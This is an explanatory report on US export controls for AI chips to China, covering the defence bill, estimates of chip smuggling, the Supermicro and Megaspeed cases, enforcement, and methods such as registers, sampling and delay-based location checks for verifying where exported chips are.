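BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, its exceptions for allies and small orders, its special status for data centres and its control on model weights. Direct sales to China still face a presumption of denial, except for the weaker chips that qualify for case-by-case review.

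### The defence bill

BIS can rewrite this rule as quickly as it wrote it, so some members of Congress want to put chip controls into law. They have attached three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Support grew in November after reports about Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

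*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the bills in the final package, according to people who spoke to Eastland. As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the text, and Congress still had to pass the package.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. As Eastland describes the ban, the administration could still license the H200, which is a generation older. Trump has also said repeatedly that China should not have Blackwell chips. The ban could therefore have little immediate effect on direct sales, although a future president would need Congress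 to change the policy. The bill would also restrict Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, which would give the November rule's aim a stronger legal basis.

An earlier version of the bill, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before granting certain licences. Congress could then have blocked a licence by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would normally have needed a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop a sale he wanted.

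The Chip Security Act would direct the department to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or monitor the stock of them. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its software for this purpose.

The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose American controls on their companies' sales to China. An earlier version banned ASML and other toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this provision to require American permission instead. China will provide about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, so the bill could cost the company far more than chip controls now cost Nvidia, which has told investors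 to expect no revenue from China.

The White House helped draft the three bills but had not endorsed them by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In 2025 the White House and Nvidia got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill. The act would have given American customers first claim on scarce chips. The final stage of negotiation, when the administration usually asks for changes, has now ended with few changes to the three bills.

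### The case for selling

Supporters of sales want the world, including China, to build AI on American technology. A Chinese developer who uses Nvidia chips also writes software for them, which makes it hard to switch to Huawei. If Washington blocks the sale, the developer has to switch, and its money and engineering work help improve Huawei's products, which could then compete with Nvidia's in other countries too. Nvidia and AMD made part of this argument when they warned the administration that overly broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip development, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

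Supporters also argue that sales to China pay for research. The American chip industry's trade association told BIS that China had accounted for 35% of US chip sales in 2022 and that this revenue was critical to the industry's technological lead (SIA, 2024). That figure covers all chips, including those in phones and cars, so it overstates the revenue that AI controls put at risk. The argument is also weak while AI chips are scarce, though it would be stronger in a glut. If TSMC can't make enough AI chips for American customers, Nvidia can sell elsewhere most of what it doesn't sell to China.

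A middle position is to sell China older chips under conditions. China would get useful hardware but not the best, and the United States would keep some of the market. The H200 policy follows this reasoning. It depends on the older chips being much less useful, but a buyer can partly make up for weaker chips by installing more of them. About 2.5 H200s do as much arithmetic as one GB200, although they need more space and power.

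### The case for denial

Opponents object that a cluster used to train a chatbot can also train systems for surveillance, electronic warfare or intelligence analysis, and that American officials cannot inspect what happens inside a Chinese data centre. BIS cited military uses as the reason for the first controls. Opponents therefore give little weight to promises of civilian use, particularly when approved buyers include Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

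They also want the United States to stay ahead in AI. Chinese companies have strong researchers and plenty of electricity but much less computing power, so each chip sold to them eases their most serious shortage. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, advised David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, against H200 sales. He dismissed one critic's objections to his AI OVERWATCH Act as "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points". Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, want to close every route to advanced chips, including overseas rentals.

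Much of the disagreement is about whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. An H200 sold to Alibaba gives China more computing power and takes little business from Huawei if Huawei can sell every chip it makes, but it takes away a customer if Huawei has chips it can't sell. Chinese factories have limited output, which favours denial in the short term. Over a longer period, a protected home market gives those factories a reason to expand, as supporters of sales predict, so advocates of denial also want the MATCH Act's controls on chipmaking equipment.

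The answer also depends on when the lead in AI matters most. People who expect the decisive advances within two or three years will care most about how many chips China has now, while those who expect a contest lasting decades have more reason to worry about Huawei's growth. Dependence on American chips would give Washington influence in that longer contest only if Chinese companies kept buying them, and repeated policy changes since 2022 have given those companies good reason to look for another supplier.

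## Smuggling, enforcement and the effect of the controls

The effect of the export controls depends on how many restricted chips reach China anyway, and some clearly do. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Published estimates of the quantity range from under 300,000 H100 equivalents to several million.

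### Estimates of the number of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It combines two estimates, one of the chips leaving the legal supply chain (diversion) and one of the chips on sale in China (resale).

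To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of that computing power. Epoch AI then reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro hardware reached China, and between none and all of the Megaspeed hardware. Using the midpoints of these ranges and Epoch AI's assumption that reports are about 80% accurate gives a total of roughly 153,000 H100e.

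The last step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

smuggled compute ≈ credible known cases ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI's central assumption is that 25% of smuggled compute comes to light, which in this simplified version gives about 610,000 H100e. Its full simulation gives 530,000. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible. In the simplified version, a 10% rate gives 1.5 million H100e and an 80% rate gives 190,000. Almost all the uncertainty therefore comes from the assumed detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

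To estimate smuggling from resale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. Selling restricted American chips is legal in China, so vendors advertise and reporters can find them. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 700,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with an even wider range than the first method gave.

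Other estimates are similar, but they share some evidence. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips entered China in 2024. One of their sources was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings (CNAS 2025). The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist called the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method.

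Trade records offer more independent evidence. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, since smugglers have a strong reason to mislead Malaysian customs and Chinese importers have little reason to mislead their own. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as goods that passed through Malaysia from somewhere else.

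SemiAnalysis made a larger estimate in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that the research firm used a model of chip production and destinations to estimate that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia hardware is in China. The estimate excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, such as the H20. SemiAnalysis also claims that the US Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion.

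SemiAnalysis gives no chip count, and the number of chips depends on what the 1.5 GW covers. If it is the rated power of the chips alone, as Tom's Hardware assumes, it equals about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s. That is between 2.1 and 3.8 million H100e, well above Epoch AI's range. If it includes servers, cooling and other overhead, the total falls by about half, to between 1.1 and 1.9 million H100e, which overlaps Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis's estimate also covers almost a year more of shipments than Epoch AI's.

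| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 chips |
| Zakaria for 2025, added to the CNAS figure for 2024 | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million H100e |
| SemiAnalysis | Published November 2026 | Over 1.5 GW | 1.1–3.8 million H100e (calculated) |

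Scripps News reported a still larger claim from Culper Research, which said in May that Chinese users accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's chip sales through diversion and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Culper is a short seller, so it profits when the shares it bets against fall.

Neither Epoch AI nor SemiAnalysis can observe whether the chips are in use, and some may be broken or in storage. Many Chinese vendors sell only a few dozen chips at a time, and 100,000 chips scattered among hundreds of buyers can't train a frontier model the way a single cluster of that size could.

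### The Supermicro indictment

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence: Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of Supermicro's founders; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The men are presumed innocent, and Chang was still a fugitive when the charges became public.

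According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for itself. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went on to China. The only figure they give for servers reaching China is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025, or roughly 29,000 H100e.

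The manufacturer checked its customer, but prosecutors say the defendants and the customer's executives supplied false documents, and that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working copies of the servers for an audit in August 2025. They allegedly prepared some of the same copies for a Commerce Department inspection. If this is true, the manufacturer was relying on information from the people it needed to check, one of whom sat on its board. The audit also came three months after the shipments, and an auditor who only counted servers would have found the expected number.

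The indictment doesn't name Supermicro or its chief executive, Charles Liang, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2026). Converge Digest reports that Supermicro put Liaw and Chang on leave.

Investigators can also find a scheme by chance. Prosecutors in Taiwan accuse nine people of arranging to export 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers reached China with papers that listed Japan as the destination. The authorities discovered the alleged scheme while investigating drug smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware. The courts have not yet decided the case.

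### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that installs Nvidia chips in data centres and rents the chips out. It began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in March 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia's inspectors had found about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites.

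The 50,000 missing chips are the main public evidence against Megaspeed, but they don't prove smuggling. The chips could have been in transit, in storage or at sites the inspectors hadn't visited. Tom's Hardware cites a report that a former Megaspeed executive helped smuggle 240,000 GPUs, more than the company was known to have imported by November 2025.

The official investigation has moved slowly. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the dates from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. It had not announced charges as of the joint statement in mid-November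 2026.

Being on Nvidia's list may not have stopped the supply of chips. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed. If both accounts are right, the department approved sales to a company it was investigating for smuggling.

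Accounts also conflict over why the case changed hands. The Times reported that Commerce agents had spent months on it before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took over, according to Lau and colleagues. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department.

The case became a public scandal in late October 2026, after reports that Huang had a personal relationship with the former executive, whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. These were the first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

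One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Apex lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix in 2024, and that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and plans to challenge it. It says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says it obeys American export law and has hired a US law firm to verify this. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still looking. He also said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

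Observers disagree about how much the blacklisting will change. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, concludes that it will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's supply, because it lacks a designation that would extend it to goods made abroad and TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. On this reading, BIS would now normally refuse a licence that it might otherwise have granted. The reply seems right for advanced chips, though weaker foreign-made ones could still get through. The listing also came 17 months after Nvidia's own ban.

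### The capacity to enforce

BIS polices all kinds of sensitive exports, not just chips, and Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2024. The servers that allegedly reached China in a few weeks of 2025 cost more than two and a half times that amount.

Prosecutors have nonetheless become more active. By mid-November 2026 they had charged 17 people in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling. The Commerce Department says its fines have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration, but that figure covers export-control cases in general, so it is a poor guide to the risk chip smugglers face.

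Fines need to be large to deter smuggling, because the profits are high. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler who buys $100 million worth of servers can make $50–100 million. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the fine would have to be $200–400 million to cancel the expected profit. Prison is a further deterrent, and the most serious charge in the Supermicro case carries up to 20 years. However, American prosecutors may be unable to reach a broker in China.

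Paying informants is one way to catch more smugglers. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected because of their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Someone whose tip led to a $200 million fine could receive $20–60 million. That could tempt a warehouse manager or shipping agent, who would know things an inspector can't see. The incentive is much weaker when the smuggler is a shell company with no assets, because the reward depends on BIS collecting the fine.

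Nvidia has also promised to do more. Foreign neoclouds will have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that checks the identity and location of chips, and Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) also lists a new chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* notes that the company had long lobbied against tight controls.

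Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported by late 2025. Nvidia has not explained how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because once chips are no longer scarce, it could lose a sale by rejecting a customer.

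Huang argued that no company can stop smuggling alone, because Nvidia often sells to a server maker, which sells to a distributor, and the chips go missing several sales later. This fairly describes the supply chain, but it doesn't fully explain the Megaspeed case, in which Nvidia's own inspectors had visited the data centres.

Even a well-funded BIS would have little power inside China. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has military ties, has been on the Entity List since 2001. It bought four H200s for $250,000 in October 2026, according to procurement records described by Scripps News. The records are no longer on the university's website.

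### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own production. Adding the median estimate for smuggling gives about 1.9 million, or 9% of the world's AI compute. The low and high smuggling estimates give shares of 7% and 14%. The United States had very roughly five to ten times as much compute as China, depending on the smuggling estimate.

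The controls also made legal compute expensive. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US began requiring licences for them in April 2025. Epoch AI equates these with about 220,000 H100e, or around $82,000 per H100e. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100e, so even at double that price they would have cost less than half as much as H20s for the same arithmetic. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because its fast memory makes it more useful for running models than its arithmetic speed suggests, but the price gap helps explain why buyers turned to smugglers.

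Smuggling seems to have grown when the legal supply shrank. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China between April and July 2025, while the H20 was unavailable. However, Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips were reaching the market around the same time, so buyers might have turned to smugglers even without the H20 ban. By Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, and the rest of the growth came from more powerful chips.

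Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that compute rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's total AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

The think tank's forecast for 2027 may now be too high, since the November rule restricts such rentals. But if the rule closes the rental market without reducing demand, some customers will turn to smugglers and others to Huawei. SemiAnalysis prefers to let Chinese developers rent from trusted providers under American supervision. The US cannot supervise the use of smuggled chips in this way.

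ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without identity checks on customers or a similar scheme. Rentals are the easiest place to start, since providers already keep billing records.

### Huawei and domestic production

Chinese factories can't yet replace the missing imports. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China, according to Epoch AI. American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Its best chip that year was roughly comparable to the H100, so on these figures smugglers supplied more than twice as much compute as Huawei could. The officials had an interest in showing that the controls were working, and Huawei's real output may have been higher.

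Shortages of high-bandwidth memory and manufacturing equipment limit Chinese chip production. Chinese companies were not yet mass-producing this memory by 2025, so Huawei depended on foreign supplies. China cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and even its older production lines use foreign tools. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that without foreign tools Chinese factories could not make even the small quantities of chips and memory they make today. The article criticises Washington for arguing about chip sales while doing almost nothing about the tools.

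Software is a further obstacle, since most large Chinese technology companies still train their models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. DeepSeek plans to switch and train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950, but is aiming for 2027. If it succeeds, other Chinese developers will have good evidence that they can train without Nvidia.

### What Chinese models reveal

The controls are meant to slow Chinese AI, so the most obvious test is how far Chinese models are behind American ones. The gap seems to have narrowed. When China's Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, observers saw it as a major step by open-weight models (which anyone can download) towards the leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

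The narrowing gap between Chinese and American models is weak evidence about the effect of the controls. A company with few chips has a strong reason to find more efficient training methods, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 show how much such methods can achieve. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and the outputs of American models. The gap might therefore have narrowed further without the controls. A model's quality is also a poor guide to how many users its developer can serve, which depends on chips for inference.

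Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a November post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The claim deserves little weight until other researchers have confirmed it. Even if he is right, the companies may not have used smuggled chips. They could have rented Blackwells in Malaysia or elsewhere, which was generally thought to be legal before the November rule.

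### Why the same evidence supports opposite conclusions

CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) argues that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly. Epoch AI's median estimate supports this view, since it implies that about a third of the compute in China arrived illegally. Defenders of the controls can argue that they work because, by the same estimate, the smuggled chips made up only 3% of the world's AI compute, about as much as xAI alone had at the time, and because Chinese buyers often paid well above the normal price.

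Critics of the controls compare the number of smuggled chips with zero, which is what the rules are supposed to allow, while defenders compare China's total with what it would have had if its companies could buy freely, which nobody can observe. If Chinese companies would have owned 20% of the world's AI compute without the controls, they would have had about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. They had 1.5 to 2.8 million, including smuggled chips, so the shortfall would be between 30% and 63%. If they would have owned only 10%, or 2 million, the high estimate for smuggling would mean that the controls had not reduced China's total.

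Chinese policy also contributed to the shortfall. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, which probably helped Huawei. It would be a mistake to count the chips that China kept out as a success for the American controls.

A better measure would be the difference between what Chinese companies and others pay for the same computing power. If the controls had no effect, an hour on an H100 would cost a Chinese developer about the same as anyone else. The high prices of smuggled chips suggest that the controls have an effect, but the mark-up varies a lot. Epoch AI lists one case in which servers bought for $50 million sold for more than $103 million, and another in which servers bought for $180 million sold for $230 million. Rental prices matter just as much, because a Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia at the normal rate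 loses little from being unable to import them, even if smuggled chips are expensive.

The November rule is a chance to make this measurement. If it works, rents for Chinese customers should rise relative to everyone else's after the licence deadline of 17 February 2027, and the price of smuggled chips should rise too. If neither changes, Chinese companies have probably found other suppliers.

Prices alone would not distinguish a large increase in smuggled Nvidia chips from one in Huawei's output, because either would lower prices. To find out, BIS could take a random sample of the serial numbers of chips exported to Southeast Asia and check where each chip is now. If 50 out of 1,000 were missing, the true share of missing chips would probably be between about 4% and 7%, though some might be missing for innocent reasons. The sample would include smuggling that no journalist or prosecutor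 had noticed, so it would also replace the guess about detection rates on which Epoch AI's range mostly depends.

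## Methods for locating chips and checking their use

Officials can check whether exported chips are still where the buyer promised to keep them by studying a data centre from outside, following serial numbers through sales records, visiting the site, or timing a signal from the chips. These methods don't show what the chips are computing, which an inspector can learn only from the cloud company's records or from monitoring mechanisms in the hardware.

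### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI finds large data centres through public documents, then estimates their size from permits and satellite images. It estimates power from cooling equipment and the number of chips from power, and errors build up with each step.

Suppose analysts estimate from the images that a site has 1,000 MW of IT power. With Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, the real figure is probably between about 710 and 1,400 MW. If the site has the same chips as Abilene, where a megawatt supports about 1,240 H100e, it holds between 0.9 and 1.7 million H100e. If the chips might be Huawei's, which provide 480 H100e per megawatt, the low end falls to about 340,000.

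An electricity meter is more exact than a satellite image, but the reading still depends on the type of chip and how heavily it is used. A power contract is less reliable because a site may not use all the power it books. Malaysia's trade minister gave the example of a data centre that books 100 MW and uses only 50, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Power records are more useful for checking whether a site is running the chips it has imported. A site that has imported 10,000 H100s should draw roughly 10 MW more than before, and if its consumption never rises, the chips are either switched off or somewhere else.

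Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect clusters only down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size fits in a building of 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which few buildings that small have. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container cooled by air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

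The 10 MW limit rests on a single analysis by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Even 10,000 H100s can reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, assuming 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

Power records don't narrow the search much at the smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and US officials have identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

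Epoch AI has traced 78% of the world's AI chips to an owner but has located the sites of only about 15%. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and this is their rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They think nobody can rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents if its owner is trying to hide it.

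### Registers from factory to disposal

A chip register reduces the need to search for chips because it lists each one before anyone can hide it. The manufacturer enters the chip under a unique number, and each later holder reports the transfer. The last entry records the chip's destruction, which must be proven because an owner could otherwise claim that any missing chip had been scrapped.

The factory is the best place to start locating chips because, according to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips more advanced than 14 nanometres in 2023. Ansari also describes a possible safeguard against copied serial numbers. Tiny manufacturing differences make each chip behave slightly differently, which could serve as a fingerprint, but the technique needs more research.

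A new register would miss chips already sold unless their owners declared them. If the total number of chips kept growing at its current rate, the undeclared chips would soon be a small share of it, but a government worried about one hidden cluster could not wait for that.

No complete register exists today, so an auditor has to reconstruct a chip's history from invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates the effectiveness of this method as low. A few large distributors supply a scattered network of small resellers, and some of the documents may be forged. BIS's export records show how many chips went to a customer over time, but not how many the customer has now.

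Even partial records can help trace chips. In November 2026 Bloomberg found a serial number in Chinese loan documents and looked it up in a public warranty database. The number belonged to a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China (Thomas, 2026, *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle*).

### Inspection by random sample

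An inspector does not have to check every chip. If chips are missing at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

If 5% of the chips are missing and an inspector checks 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Checking 59 raises it to 95%. Fifty checks work almost as well for 100,000 chips as for 5,000, because the chance depends mainly on the number checked and the share missing. If only 1% are missing, which is 1,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000, 50 checks have a 39% chance of finding one, and the inspector needs about 300 checks to reach 95%.

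The inspector must choose serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips. Choosing chips from the racks would not reveal missing ones, since every chip on a rack is present. The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises fakes. If a dummy replaces each missing chip and the inspector spots only half the dummies, the chance that 50 checks reveal a missing chip falls from 92% to 72%.

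The alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case shows this is a practical worry. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work, look for altered labels and confirm the identity of the people showing them around. They rate on-site inspection as highly effective but costly and invasive, and would reserve it for risky exports or sites where something else looks wrong.

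A video inspection is cheaper but easier to stage, and they rate its effectiveness as medium. Their most unusual proposal is to ask an owner, at short notice, to send back a particular chip. They expect such requests to be highly effective, since an owner who no longer has the chip can't return it, but nobody uses them for export controls yet.

Staffing limits all of these methods. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than twice its 2024 budget, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that the agency would still be short of staff. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

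### Timing a reply

Delay-based location verification lets officials check a chip's location without visiting it. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

The time the reply takes sets a limit on the chip's distance from the server. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, and the signal has to go both ways:

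maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the signal travels through fibre, a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Radio signals travel faster through air, so a cautious official would allow 1,500 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay.

Malaysia is a good place to use this method. A chip in the state of Johor, just across the water, could respond to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take almost 20 milliseconds to respond over fibre. The method is harder to use in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border.

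A slow reply is weak evidence of a chip's location, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Measurements from several servers give a better estimate, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine them. Past measurements show how delay relates to distance for each server, and the most likely location is the one that best fits all the replies.

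Tests suggest that the method is accurate enough for most countries. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used 167 landmarks to place a rented Nvidia V100 within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. It located a newer B200, which had more landmarks nearby, to within 44 km. The test identified each chip by the pattern of delays inside it rather than by a secret key. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an earlier demonstration on H100s that used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks.

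Two people told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracks the location of its own AI chips to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

Landmark servers would cost little compared with the chips. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a few dozen landmarks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gave a higher estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. That would total $2.5–12.5 million a year, and even the top figure is less than the price of two racks of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs.

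Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and not invasive, and Ansari calls the software version "near-term". Both ratings depend on the key staying secret, since timing alone shows only that some machine replied. A chip must also be switched on and connected to reply, so the method helps little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when some disappear. Officials would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to inspect.

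Stronger protection would need extra hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) describe a separate security processor that shares a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. Opening the case could destroy the chip. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and that mass production and fitting the cases to existing chips would take another year.

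### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia and its trade association have given different answers about whether location tracking is possible. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for software-based verification, Nvidia has called it "technically feasible to develop". In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, doubted that the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act were feasible.

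Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply with it. Nvidia did not confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Customers install the software to monitor the health and location of their GPUs. It combines data from the servers with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

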